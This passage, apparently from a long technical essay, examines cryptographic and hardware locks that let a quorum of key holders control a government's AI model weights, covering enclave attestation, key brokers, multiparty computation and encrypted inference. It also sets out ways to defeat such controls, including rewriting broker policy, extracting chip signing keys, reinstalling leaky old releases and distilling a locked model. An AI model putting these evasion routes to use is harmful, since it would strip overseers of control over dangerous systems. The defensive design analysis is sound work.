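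Expiry also depends on a clock that the owner cannot turn back. A drone can get the time from satellites, but its owner can feed it a false signal. Counting operating hours inside the enclave avoids that problem, but a drone in storage keeps its unused hours. A ministry that stored 1,000 drones with 10 hours left on each would have 10,000 hours of flight that no later vote could cancel.

Designers could reduce the danger by giving each drone only the small network it needs to stay in the air and recognise obstacles. The larger model that chooses targets and coordinates the fleet could stay at a base under the quorum's control. If the holders then refused a renewal, the ministry would still have drones that could fly, but it would need human pilots to direct them. However, drones in lawful use would also stop receiving directions whenever an enemy jammed the link to the base.

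## The Weight Custody Manifest: keys released only to approved hardware

The large model that stays at the base would run on servers, whose enclaves have far more room than a drone's. A server enclave can hold a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system), and some NVIDIA GPUs can protect the memory that contains the weights. A ministry could then run a locked model without letting its administrators read the weights, as long as the key goes only to machines with this protection switched on. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside enclaves, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for controlling who gets the key.

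Companies usually buy enclaves to hide their own data from whoever runs the machine. The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) instead "protects the model from the customer," OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, said in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. In the coup scenario, WCM would protect the model from the ministry, which is the customer.

### Enclaves and attestation

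An enclave keeps data readable only inside the processor. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that hardware isolation protects the processor's internal storage, and a temporary key encrypts data that moves to main memory. An administrator who copies that memory gets only encrypted data. Anthropic's design for running confidential models also requires debugging functions to be off, because debuggers let programmers read memory.

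Attestation gives someone outside the building evidence that this protection is on. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a measurement, which is a short fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing a single character of the software changes the measurement, and nobody knows how to write a second program that produces the same one. The processor then signs the measurement with a secret key unique to the chip. The manufacturer's certificates let a remote computer check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

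The measurement has to cover everything that could read the weights, including the operating system. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, tested this on Intel's enclave technology for virtual machines. They packed the AI program and its libraries into a read-only image, then had the machine measure the image, the operating system's core and the start-up settings. In one test they altered the program but kept its reported name the same, and in another they altered the start-up settings. Both changes produced measurements that were not on the approved list, and the checks rejected the machine before it received any secrets.

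### From the challenge to the sealed key

Siddique describes the standard in more detail in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them. It lists the measurements of approved software and the evidence the hardware must supply. The model's builder signs it, and so does the custodian, who runs the key service that WCM calls the key broker.

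An unlocking goes as follows:

1. The software in the enclave requests a challenge, a random value that the broker will accept only once.
2. The enclave creates a temporary pair of transport keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave, can decrypt it.
3. The processor signs a statement that ties together the challenge, the measurement and the public transport key. If the policy requires a protected GPU, the GPU supplies signed evidence as well.
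4. The broker checks the signatures, the manufacturer's certificates and whether anyone has revoked them. It also checks that the challenge is current and that the measurement is on the manifest's list.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the public transport key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The challenge prevents the ministry from reusing old evidence. Suppose the ministry runs approved software on Monday and records the signed statement, then on Tuesday installs a version that saves the weights to disk. Monday's statement still has a genuine signature, but it contains Monday's challenge, and the broker has since issued a new one.

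The transport key prevents a different attack, in which the ministry passes Tuesday's challenge to an honest enclave in the next rack and presents the reply as its own. The broker would accept the reply but would encrypt the model's key so that only the honest enclave could decrypt it.

The system built by Li and colleagues shows exactly how such a binding can work. Their enclave computes

d = SHA-512(p, n, K, s, r, w, h)

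and places the result, which is 64 bytes long, in the statement that the processor signs. SHA-512 is a standard fingerprint function. Here n is the 32-byte challenge and K is the public key of the connection. The other values identify the protocol (p), the session (s), the checker's role (r), the software (w) and the start-up log (h). The checker already knows what these values should be, so it computes d independently and rejects the statement if the results differ. An attacker who substitutes another public key therefore needs a new signature from the processor.

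WCM also lets the custodian withdraw access later. The software has to renew its authorisation at set intervals, and if the authorisation lapses, it must stop answering and wipe the key. For a quorum lock, the software would have to wipe the decrypted weights too, since the model can keep running without the key. Siddique cautions that a Python program changing its status to "stopped" does not prove that the computer has cleared its memory.

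### What OPAQUE ran and what its test suite covers

OPAQUE says it ran the whole exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and on separate AMD and Intel servers with enclaves in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds would let the key holders' own experts compile the source code they had read and confirm that it gives the approved measurement, but they are not evidence that the lock resists an attack.

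Anyone can download WCM's software and test suite, but running them does not reproduce the hardware runs. Help Net Security found that the introductory example runs the broker and the AI workload in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran a public example, it correctly released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a modified one, but it loaded no weights and used no enclave.

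The test suite contains 91 checks, in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover signatures on the manifest, the release of keys, custody while the model runs, and the ancestry of derived models. All 91 passed, but the suite uses made-up certificates instead of the manufacturers' and skips the cryptographic check of GPU evidence, which is essential for a large model. Siddique calls the suite a self-test and says it is no substitute for independent certification.

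The public tests are decent evidence that the software applies its rules consistently, but for now only OPAQUE's own statements support the claim that real chips enforce those rules. The specification is a developer preview that has not reached version 1.0, so its rules may still change.

### Splitting the broker's key among the holders

In WCM's basic arrangement, one custodian runs the broker. Two parties sign the manifest to approve a policy, so their signatures do not act as a quorum for each unlocking. Once both have signed, the broker can release the key as often as the policy allows. A ministry that served as its own custodian would face no check.

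This could become a quorum lock if each holder ran a separate broker with one share of the master key. In a six-of-nine lock, the enclave would send its evidence to all nine brokers. Each broker would check the evidence and encrypt its share for the enclave, which would combine any six shares to recover the master key.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a working model for this part of the design. EigenAI is a platform that lets outsiders check an AI system's answers by rerunning the request and comparing the two outputs byte by byte. To keep requests private, the platform encrypts each request and answer under a public key and splits the matching private key among a network of key servers.

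When someone disputes an answer, several members of the network start enclaves with the approved software. Each key server independently checks an enclave's attestation, including its freshness, and then sends the enclave its share of the private key over an encrypted connection. The enclave rebuilds the key in memory, decrypts the request and the disputed answer, reruns the model, and then erases the key.

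This key protects the requests and answers but does not encrypt the weights. An EigenAI enclave can discard its secrets after one rerun, whereas a ministry's model has to keep its decrypted weights in memory for as long as it runs, so erasure achieves less there. Erasing the master key right after loading would still be worthwhile, because someone who broke into the enclave an hour later would find the weights of one version but no key to decrypt others.

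Having each server run its own check also limits the damage a corrupt holder can do. If five of nine holders sent their shares to an unapproved machine, it would still be one share short. The benefit shrinks if the servers have a common weakness. If nine governments all installed OPAQUE's software, a bug in it would affect all of them, and if six of them rented servers from one cloud company, an intruder there might reach six shares at once.

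Rebuilding the key inside an enclave also keeps the machine that combines the shares from retaining a copy of the whole key, a risk described in the first section. But whoever generates the master key before it is split could also keep a copy. To prevent that, the holders would need to generate the key in an enclave too, or use a method that creates the shares without ever forming the whole key.

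### When owner and client both approve the machine

Li and colleagues' system also requires a second approval from the person whose data the model will process. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes a model's behaviour by adding small matrices to weights that stay fixed. The fixed model, Qwen3-0.6B, is public. The 392 added matrices belong to an owner who wants to keep them secret, the input belongs to a client, and a cloud company operates the machine.

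The owner and the client each open a connection to the enclave, send their own challenge and judge the evidence by their own policy, so neither has to trust the other's check. If satisfied, the owner sends the decryption key for the added matrices and the client sends the input. If either refuses, the client gets no answer.

The owner approves once per load by sending the key, and later clients use the copy already loaded. A client decides again for each new connection, but only about its own data. With a ministry's model, the key holders would take the owner's role and the ministry would be the client. The ministry would then approve its own requests, and the key holders would have no further say until the next load.

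The researchers also closed a gap between checking a file and using it. If a program verifies a model file's fingerprint and then gives the AI library the file's location, someone who controls the storage could replace the file before the library opens it. The researchers' program instead passes the library the same bytes it checked. Without this precaution, an operator could get approval for one combination of base model and added matrices and run another.

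In 400 test dialogues, the protected service gave the same answers as the unprotected program and took 0.94% longer on average, across 12 restarts of the machine. Both programs ran inside the same enclave, so this figure includes the time added by the service's extra steps but not by the enclave itself. The model has only 0.6 billion weights and ran without a GPU, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the approval procedure than for protecting a model a hundred times larger.

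The researchers' strict policy accepted only processors whose security-critical components were up to date, but the cloud machine reported that its own were out of date. They recorded the refusals under the strict policy separately, then accepted the outdated status for the experiment while keeping the other checks. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but a quorum of key holders would face the same choice with the ministry's servers, and refusing would shut down a service that the police or army was using.

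### A thousand loads

Under session key release, every load can have a new challenge, a new transport key and even a new master key, but it decrypts the same weights. If plaintext can escape at each load with probability p, independently of the other loads, the lock survives n loads with probability

(1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, the chance of no escape is 0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%. By the 693rd load, it is more likely than not that an escape has occurred. For a 99% chance of no escape in 1,000 loads, p would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

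Ten servers that each reload the model once a day would reach a thousand loads in 100 days. They would make 3,650 loads in a year, and the lock would have a 2.6% chance of surviving that year. If they reloaded once a month, they would make 120 loads a year and the chance would be 89%. Asking the holders more often therefore weakens the lock if each request involves decrypting the weights again.

WCM's renewals avoid part of this problem, because the model stays loaded while the broker rechecks its authorisation. But the plaintext also stays in memory, and the risk of an escape may grow with running time as well as with the number of loads.

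The chances would not really be independent, because every load relies on the same type of enclave. Suppose the enclave is perfect except for a 10% chance that the ministry already knows how to open this type. The lock then has a 90% chance of surviving, whether the ministry loads the model once or a thousand times. The formula fits rare accidents better, such as a fault that occasionally writes part of the memory to an unprotected log. In either case, only a stronger enclave or fewer exposures would improve the odds.

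### What repeated approval gives the holders

Repeated approval still gives the holders information. Each broker can record when a machine requested the key and which software it was running, and the ministry cannot alter records it doesn't hold. If the ministry said it needs 20 servers and the brokers receive requests from 200, the holders can ask why before they release anything more.

The holders can also refuse the next load, though a ministry planning a coup could avoid this by not restarting its servers. Expiry would still cut off a model that is already running, if the enclave enforces it. The host computer decides when the virtual machine runs, so the operator can try to evade expiry by pausing the machine just before a renewal is due. After a pause, the approved software has to get the time from a source the ministry cannot falsify before answering another request. Siddique leaves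 the choice of time source to the team that deploys the model.

### Who can edit the release policy

Someone has to be able to change the policy the broker follows. In the cloud key service from the first section, one administrator could change it with a simple edit. Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, may have a similar weakness because, as Confidential AI explains, its usual key release relies on the Kubernetes control software to verify each program.

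Attestation replaces the administrator's word with the processor's signature. WCM also "pins" the manifest, meaning that the broker stores the identity of the approved manifest in advance. A ministry that wrote its own manifest and signed it correctly would still be refused, because a valid signature from an unknown party carries no authority. But an administrator of the broker could change the pin, along with several other settings:

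| Setting | What an administrator could achieve by changing it |
|---|---|
| Pinned manifest | Release the key to software that the holders never approved |
| Trusted certificates | Accept evidence from a chip that does not exist |
| Required security status | Accept processors with known flaws |
| Revocation checks | Accept chips that the manufacturer no longer trusts |
| Renewal interval | Let a session outlast the holders' refusal |

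WCM's protection depends heavily on which certificates the broker trusts. The public example must accept made-up evidence to run on any laptop. If someone configured a real broker to trust the same kind of made-up certificates, an ordinary program with no enclave could obtain the real key.

Separate brokers make such edits harder, because in a six-of-nine lock an administrator who rewrites one broker's policy gains only one of the six shares needed. The holders also have to avoid a shared management console, since anyone who could update all nine brokers would have the whole quorum's power. Emergency access can create the same weakness. If a single official can override the brokers during a war, a leader could unlock the weights with only that official's help and a declared emergency.

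### Approved code that leaks

Even an honest broker checks only that the software is approved. Siddique warns, "An attested application with an approved export function still has that function."

Other routes are easier to overlook. When a program crashes, the operating system may save its memory to disk so engineers can find the cause. When memory runs short, it may temporarily move some of the memory's contents to disk. Li and colleagues disabled both features, removed the interactive consoles, and ran the AI program under an account with very few rights. The key holders' auditors would have to check the ministry's software for all of this.

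In Anthropic's design, a program called the loader stands between the accelerator, the chip that runs the model, and the rest of the system. The loader accepts only programs signed by the company's build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. As long as the loader runs correctly, the confidentiality rules hold whatever the rest of the system does, so auditors can concentrate on the loader and the signed programs.

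If the approved measurement covers only the loader, whoever holds the signing key could get round the lock, as on a drone. The build server can sign a new program, and the loader will accept it without a new decision by the quorum. The reviewers in Anthropic's design are its own engineers, which suits a company protecting its own model. A quorum that has to restrain the developer as well would need its own reviewers, and the loader would have to require their signatures too.

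No audit of the code can prevent the ministry from asking the model many questions and training a second model on the replies. Li and colleagues exclude this attack from their analysis, along with attacks that infer secrets from a processor's timing or other side effects. The imitation would probably be worse than the original. The brokers' records could reveal unusual use only if they included the number of requests as well as the number of loads.

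### Old versions whose keys still work

Old files and keys remain after an update. Suppose the ministry has received four versions of a model, all locked with the same master key. An enclave that rebuilds the key to open version 4 could also open versions 1 to 3, including one that the holders withdrew because it obeyed unlawful orders too readily. Giving each version its own master key prevents this.

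EigenAI numbers its keys by period, and its key servers automatically reject requests to help rebuild a retired key. An administrator can reverse that software rule, so deleting the shares is safer. In a six-of-nine lock, four holders can retire a version for good by deleting their shares, even if the other five object, because five shares aren't enough to rebuild the key.

They can also destroy the key to the current version, by mistake or on purpose. A ministry that depends on the model will want a backup, and the obvious one is a spare copy outside the lock. A second encrypted copy with its own quorum would be safer, though each additional quorum is another group that a leader could try to win over.

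Deleting shares does not protect against flaws in old serving software, though. Suppose auditors discover that release 12 can be made to write weights to a log, and the developer fixes the fault in release 13. As long as the brokers accept release 12, the ministry can install it and receive the key to the newest model.

To prevent this, at least four of the nine brokers have to remove release 12 from their lists. Machines already running it keep the weights until their next renewal. The holders have to act quickly whenever someone finds a serious fault, but a quorum chosen for political independence may not include anyone who reads security bulletins.

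### An operator with the chips in its own building

Researchers with physical access to enclave hardware have defeated its attestation in published attacks. This is a severe problem for WCM because the broker approves machines based on their signatures. Help Net Security points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it was made by the chip or by an attacker using a signing key taken from the chip. An attacker with that signing key could make an ordinary computer appear to be an approved enclave and receive the model's key in readable form.

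Adding holders gives no protection here. All nine brokers would check the same false statement, find the same valid signature and send their shares. They could refuse if the manufacturer had revoked the chip's certificate, but the manufacturer would first have to learn that somebody had opened that chip, and a ministry could keep that secret.

OPAQUE refers users to the published research and does not claim to have solved the problem. Intel and AMD have responded to such research by saying they did not design these enclaves to stop attacks that require physical access. That limit is defensible for a cloud customer, but it leaves out a quorum lock's main opponent, the ministry, which guards the building and so has physical access to the hardware.

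The holders could require the servers to be kept elsewhere, such as in an allied country with guards who answer to the quorum. They could then have the brokers accept only a list of known chips at that site, so a key extracted from any other chip would be useless. An army that has to operate despite jamming would probably insist on keeping the servers at its own bases, and the holders would then be relying on the chips being hard to open.

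## Computing on split or encrypted weights, so that every use needs the quorum

A model inside an enclave still runs on plaintext weights, so a ministry that can open the chip can read them. Cryptographic methods can run a model without any machine holding the plaintext weights. Andrew Trask, a machine learning researcher writing as iamtrask (2017), proposed using homomorphic encryption so that a person holding a key could control a powerful AI.

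### Trask's encrypted network

Most work that combines homomorphic encryption with AI hides a user's data from the company that runs the model. Trask instead encrypted the weights and left the data readable. Anyone with the encrypted network can run it, but its answers are encrypted too. The key holder can decrypt a single answer, or decrypt the weights and release the whole network.

Trask's program encrypts the network while its weights are still random, then trains it in encrypted form. The trained weights exist in plaintext only if the key holder decrypts them, so the developer has no unlocked copies to destroy. Training consists mostly of additions and multiplications, which the program can do on encrypted numbers, and Trask approximated the rest. For example, he replaced the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with a short sum of powers of the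 input.

He demonstrated this on a small logic problem and on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. To keep the tutorial simple, he used an encryption scheme that he called less advanced and possibly less secure than others. The demonstration is good evidence that encrypted training is possible, but not that it is practical for a large model.

Large-scale training would also need the key holders' help. The network's errors are encrypted, so a developer without the key can't tell whether training is working. If Llama 3 had been trained this way, checking the error every 100 steps would have required 12,000 decryptions over its 1,200,000 planned steps.

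Trask was thinking of a superintelligence, and commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *Building Safe A.I* doubted that encryption could contain one. One argued that the AI could persuade someone to let it out, and another that encryption would not give it the right goals. A third replied that the scheme could still protect an AI from bad actors who want to alter it. That is closer to the purpose of a quorum lock, which has to restrain the people who give a model its orders. A later post, *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, objects that the scheme's security depends on the assumption that breaking it would take too much computation, though AES-256 depends on the same kind of assumption.

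Trask gave the key to one person. Designers can involve a quorum in every use by having the holders compute jointly, or by letting the operator compute and having the holders decrypt the answer.

### Calculating with shares of the weights

In secure multiparty computation, the holders run the model themselves, each with its own share of every weight. For a weight of 7, holder A might have 31 and holder B 76, which add up to 107 and leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 100. A's share alone reveals nothing about the weight, because each weight from 0 to 99 corresponds to exactly one possible share for B.

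The operator sends both holders the public input 3. A multiplies 31 by 3 and returns 93. B multiplies 76 by 3, gets 228 and returns the remainder, 28. The operator adds the replies:

93 + 28 = 121, which leaves 21 = 7 × 3.

The holders do not have to exchange messages, because each can multiply its share by a public number on its own. If either refuses, the operator has only a random-looking number.

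In this tiny example, the operator can find the weight by dividing 21 by 3. A large network's weights are much harder to work out because its answer depends on billions of them at once. But an operator who saw the result of every layer could work out the weights one layer at a time. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes this weakness in an encrypted model for analysing DNA, where a client decrypts and re-encrypts values between segments of the model. An attacker can use such values to recover each segment's weights by ordinary regression.

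The holders therefore have to keep the 21 in split form when they pass it to the next layer. Suppose the next weight is 4, which A and B hold as 50 and 54. They need

(93 + 28) × (50 + 54).

A can calculate 93 × 50 and B can calculate 28 × 54. But the product also contains 93 × 54 and 28 × 50, which each combine a number from A with one from B. To calculate these, the holders have to exchange messages that don't reveal the numbers.

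*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses three computing parties to do this. It splits every hidden number into three pieces and gives each party two of them. The table shows 21 multiplied by 4 this way, again using remainders after division by 100.

| | Pieces of 21 | Pieces of 4 | Party's own result | Random mask | Masked result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 12 and 45 | 33 and 18 | 97 | 25 | 22 |
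| Party 2 | 45 and 64 | 18 and 53 | 47 | 60 | 7 |
| Party 3 | 64 and 12 | 53 and 33 | 40 | 15 | 55 |

Party 1 calculates 12 × 33 + 45 × 33 + 12 × 18 = 2,097, which leaves 97. The other parties use the same rule, and between them they cover all nine products exactly once. The masks add up to 100, so they hide the individual results without changing the total. Each party then sends its masked result to a neighbour, which gives every party two of the three pieces of the product. The pieces add up correctly:

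22 + 7 + 55 = 84 = 21 × 4.

Operations that treat positive and negative numbers differently need messages too. Suppose the numbers from 50 to 99 stand for negative ones, so 98 means −2. If A has 31, the hidden number is 7 when B has 76, but −2 when B has 67. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so A can't apply it without B's help.

Many language models use GELU, a smoother version of ReLU. Dong and colleagues approximated it as zero for inputs below −4, as the input itself above 3, and with two polynomials in between. The parties must not learn which range a hidden number falls in, so they calculate all the pieces and multiply the wrong ones by a hidden zero. These comparisons and multiplications take many rounds of messages, and the parties often must finish one round before starting the next.

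### What the holders can see and stop

Splitting the weights lets the holders stop a running model by switching off their machines, and the operator has no copy to continue with. Someone who seizes one PUMA party's machine gets only random-looking pieces.

But any two PUMA parties together have every piece of every weight. Dong and colleagues guarantee secrecy only if at most one party is corrupt and that party is "semi-honest", meaning that it follows the procedure while trying to learn what it can. A rival government might not follow the procedure. In the two-holder example, if A returned 94 instead of 93, the operator would calculate 22 instead of 21 and could not detect the error. A holder could return wrong numbers to disrupt a police operation while appearing to approve it.

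Dong and colleagues ran all three parties on Alibaba Cloud servers. That is fine for measuring speed, but a real quorum would need machines that no single company controls.

PUMA hides both the weights and the user's prompt from the computing parties. This would suit a hospital, but it would keep the holders from judging requests. To refuse unlawful orders, they would need to read the ministry's requests, so the ministry would have to reveal its operations to outsiders. The holders' machines would also have to approve most requests automatically.

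### Decrypting only the answer

With threshold homomorphic encryption, the operator does the heavy calculation on encrypted weights, and the quorum decrypts the result. The kind of scheme that Trask used hides a number by enlarging it and adding a small random error, called noise. A simplified version with single numbers follows the rule

key × encrypted number = 100 × original number + noise.

Suppose the key is 13 and the noise is 2. To encrypt a weight of 7, the builder calculates 7 × 100 + 2 = 702 and divides by 13 to get 54. The operator stores 54 and, to apply the weight to an input of 3, multiplies it by 3 to get 162. Decryption multiplies 162 by 13 to get 2,106, then divides by 100 to get 21.06, which rounds to the right answer, 21.

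The quorum can do this without assembling the key. Suppose A's share of the key is 5 and B's is 8. A calculates 5 × 162 = 810, B calculates 8 × 162 = 1,296, and their replies add up to 2,106. The operator could divide 810 by 162 to find A's share here, but real schemes prevent that by using far larger keys and having each holder add fresh noise to its reply.

Noise also limits how long the operator can calculate alone. Multiplying by 3 raised the noise from 2 to 6. If the operator had multiplied by 30 instead, the noise would have reached 60, and decryption would have given 211 instead of 210. The operator has to refresh the encrypted numbers before the noise grows too large. In the collective method that HE-OFT describes, every participant has to help refresh them.

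The same quorum can decrypt the weights if it chooses to. If A and B apply their shares to 54 instead of 162, they get 270 and 432, which add up to 702 and reveal the weight of 7. Multiparty computation has the same limit, because enough holders can add their shares together to recover the weights.

An operator might also trick an honest quorum by sending it encrypted weights and calling them an answer. *Cerium* (2025) describes a system for encrypted AI on several GPUs, with settings that can fit 32,768 numbers into one encrypted package. At that size, about 2.1 million false answers would reveal all 70 billion weights of the ministry's model. The holders should therefore demand proof that each result comes from an approved model and an approved input. *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators* (Ganji, 2025) describes work on such proofs, which would let a verifier confirm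 what a chip calculated without learning the user's data, but the team did not yet have a demonstration.

### How slow the methods are

Secure multiparty computation has become much faster since PUMA, although the best recent measurement uses a small model. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports a test in which two parties, each with a GPU, ran BERT-large, a text classifier from 2018 with about 340 million weights. The table compares this test with PUMA. A token is a word or word fragment.

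| Test | Parties | Time | Data exchanged | Tolerates parties that break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA: LLaMA-7B, 8 tokens in, 1 out | 3 | 200 seconds | 1.8 gigabytes | No |
| PUMA: BERT-large, 128 tokens in | 3 | 74 seconds | 27 gigabytes | No |
| FuseFSS: BERT-large, 128 tokens in | 2 | 3.0 seconds | 2.4 gigabytes | No |

On BERT-large, FuseFSS was about 25 times faster than PUMA and exchanged less than a tenth of the data. Part of the speedup comes from better hardware, since PUMA ran without GPUs. FuseFSS also needs 37 gigabytes of new keys for each run, and its 3-second runtime excludes the time to prepare and deliver them. Sending them takes about 30 seconds on a 10-gigabit link.

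Neither system was tested with anything like nine holders. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods for AI services, finds that most tests of cryptographic inference stop at models the size of BERT. Delays remain orders of magnitude longer than for an unencrypted model. Ganji accepts that these methods are resource-intensive but insists that they can scale.

Published times for homomorphic encryption are harder to apply here because most systems hide the user's prompt but leave the weights readable on the server. *AEGIS* (2026) explains that the server then multiplies encrypted inputs by plaintext weights. If the weights were encrypted too, most of these steps would multiply two encrypted numbers, which takes more computation.

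Llama 3 8B has run this way with an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens. *Cerium* used up to eight GPUs, while *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran the prompt through all 32 layers on one GPU. These are advances in protecting users, but they are not evidence about the overhead of a quorum lock.

The DNA model took 1.86 hours to process a single encrypted example of 103 tokens, in one run on one GPU without a network. It has 12 transformer blocks, the repeated units that also make up language models. *ENSI* (2025) reports the average time per input for a batch of 32 on a language model with 700 million weights. A user with one urgent question might have to wait for the whole batch, which can take longer than that average.

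Much larger models are practical if the user only wants to check that a server has run the right model. With *Maverick* (2026), a laptop could use a 400-billion-weight version of Llama 4 with this check at 7 to 15 tokens per second. Private inference needs more rounds of communication, and reducing them is still future work. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes enclaves as currently the only pragmatic way to protect language models in use.

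### What a machine in the field can wait for

A drone that analyses 30 images a second needs an answer every 33 milliseconds. FuseFSS takes 3 seconds and PUMA takes 200, so neither could steer the drone. At 15 metres per second, it would fly 45 metres while waiting for FuseFSS and 3 kilometres while waiting for PUMA.

Faster chips won't solve this if the holders are in different countries. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip to a holder 10,000 kilometres away takes at least 100 milliseconds. The drone would miss three images during a single exchange. If an answer required 1,000 consecutive exchanges, the waiting alone would take 100 seconds. Dong and colleagues placed their servers so close together that a round trip took 0.1 milliseconds, so the same 1,000 exchanges would take a tenth of a second. A real quorum could also put its machines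 in one building, but then a leader could seize them all in one raid.

In PUMA's test, the second token took another 164 seconds, so generating a 100-token instruction would take about four and a half hours. If FuseFSS's speedup on BERT-large carried over to LLaMA-7B, the same instruction would take about 11 minutes. A police force couldn't wait 11 minutes for a decision about a crowd that has started running, but it could wait that long for a plan for next week's demonstration.

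These methods could therefore lock the larger model that plans for a fleet, while each drone flies with its own small network. They would restrain the ministry only if human officers could not write the plans instead.

### Protecting a small part of the model

Protecting only part of the model would take less computation, as long as the rest were useless without it. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) explore this in *OML* for models that are "open-access, monetizable, and loyal". Users download the model and run it themselves, but they need the owner's permission for every input. They send the owner a fingerprint of the input and receive a token valid only for that input. Without the right token, the model gives poor answers.

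An ordinary program could check the token before running the model, but anyone with the file could delete the check. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to build the permission into the calculation. In their strongest practical design, the owner encrypts the weights homomorphically and decrypts only authorised answers. They estimate that this often takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much calculation, too much for a large language model today.

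Their "Melange" design protects only a small core of the model, with encryption or an enclave, and disguises the program code for the rest. If a share s of the calculation takes place in an encrypted core that is k times slower, the total cost is

(1 − s) + s × k

times that of an ordinary model. For an encryption that is 10,000 times slower, protecting 1% of the calculation makes the model about 101 times as expensive to run. Protecting 0.01% only doubles the cost.

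Cheng and colleagues give the key to a single owner, but a quorum could control the core instead. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) comes closer to that. It proposes models that work only with the approval of the community that built them.

A small core takes fewer resources to protect but may also be easier to replace. Disguised code only slows down skilled engineers, who could recover everything outside the core and train a substitute for the missing part. Cheng and colleagues calculate the attacker's cost as the price per query times the number of queries, plus the cost of training. A high price might discourage a company, but a government could pay it, and would get most of the query answers through its lawful work anyway. In the AdaLoc experiments, attackers who retrained a network without its most important 5% did poorly, which gives some reason for hope, although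 they had little data.

Splitting a model by layers is faster still. Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024), in *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, ran Llama 3.1 8B with the first and last layers on the owner's machine and the rest on two servers. This setup took 44 seconds to produce 50 tokens, compared with less than 2 seconds on one machine. They also had three servers repeat each part of the calculation, so that the owner could reject a wrong result if most of the servers were honest.

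However, each server holds its own layers in plaintext, and every intermediate result passes through the owner's machine. This is harmless in the original design because the owner already has the weights. If the ministry took the owner's place, it could record each server's inputs and outputs, then train a replacement for the layers it lacks.

Cheng and colleagues also built a version that catches unauthorised use after the fact. They train secret questions and answers into the model, and an inspector later asks those questions through the public service. If a company fails to report 10% of its uses, 50 such questions catch it with a probability of

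1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%.

The company then loses a deposit. This could work well against a business, but a police model has no public service to test, and a deposit wouldn't deter someone about to take over the government.

### Handing out uses in advance

Drones that lose contact with the holders need to carry their approvals. In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum proposed a possible tool for this, the one-time program, which can be run on only one input. If a quorum could turn a model into one-time programs, it could load 500 of them onto a drone before a mission, and the drone could then make at most 500 decisions without a connection.

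Software alone can't enforce this limit. The drone's owner can copy the file before using it and run the copy on another input. A counter inside the program doesn't help, because restoring the copy also restores the counter.

The 2008 design therefore uses memory devices that destroy part of their contents. Each device stores two secret keys, one for an input bit of 0 and one for a 1. When the user chooses a bit, the device releases the matching key and destroys the other. The program is scrambled so that it runs only with one key for each bit of the input.

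Suppose the input has two bits and the user wants to run the program on 10. The first device releases its key for 1, and the second releases its key for 0. To run the program on 11 as well, the user would need the second device's key for 1, which no longer exists and can't be recovered by copying the scrambled program.

The devices could be simpler than a smartcard, but the hardware the original design requires does not exist, according to *One-Time Programs* (2022), a blog post about building the idea with hardware in existing phones and cloud services. A ministry could also try to open the devices and read both keys.

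Size is another obstacle. A request of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, so it would use up 8,000 devices. Common scrambling methods take about 32 bytes for each basic logical step. If multiplying by one weight takes 100 such steps, a model with 7 billion weights needs

7,000,000,000 × 100 × 32 bytes = 22.4 terabytes

to produce a single token. One-time programs could more realistically protect a small check, such as whether an order carries valid permission. But the owner could remove such a check from the drone's software unless the model could not run without it.

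### Training an imitation on approved answers

Even with a perfect lock on the weights, users must still be able to see the model's answers. The ministry can save each question with its answer and train an unlocked model to respond the same way. AI developers call this distillation and lawfully use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing it to Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

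| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |

Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. An imitator can therefore keep up with the quorum's updates as long as it can query the model.

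The figures and the attribution come from Anthropic, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported them as the company's claim. Anthropic based the attribution on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from partners. It has an interest in the claim, because it competes with these companies and uses the report to argue for export controls on chips. According to Just Security, OpenAI, which also competes with DeepSeek, made a similar accusation against it to a committee of the US Congress.

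Anthropic's report is decent evidence that companies try distillation on a large scale, but it does not measure how good the resulting models became, or how much of that came from Claude rather than the companies' own research. Still, a model can learn a lot from relatively few answers. Stanford's Alpaca learned to follow instructions from 52,000 examples that one of OpenAI's models wrote.

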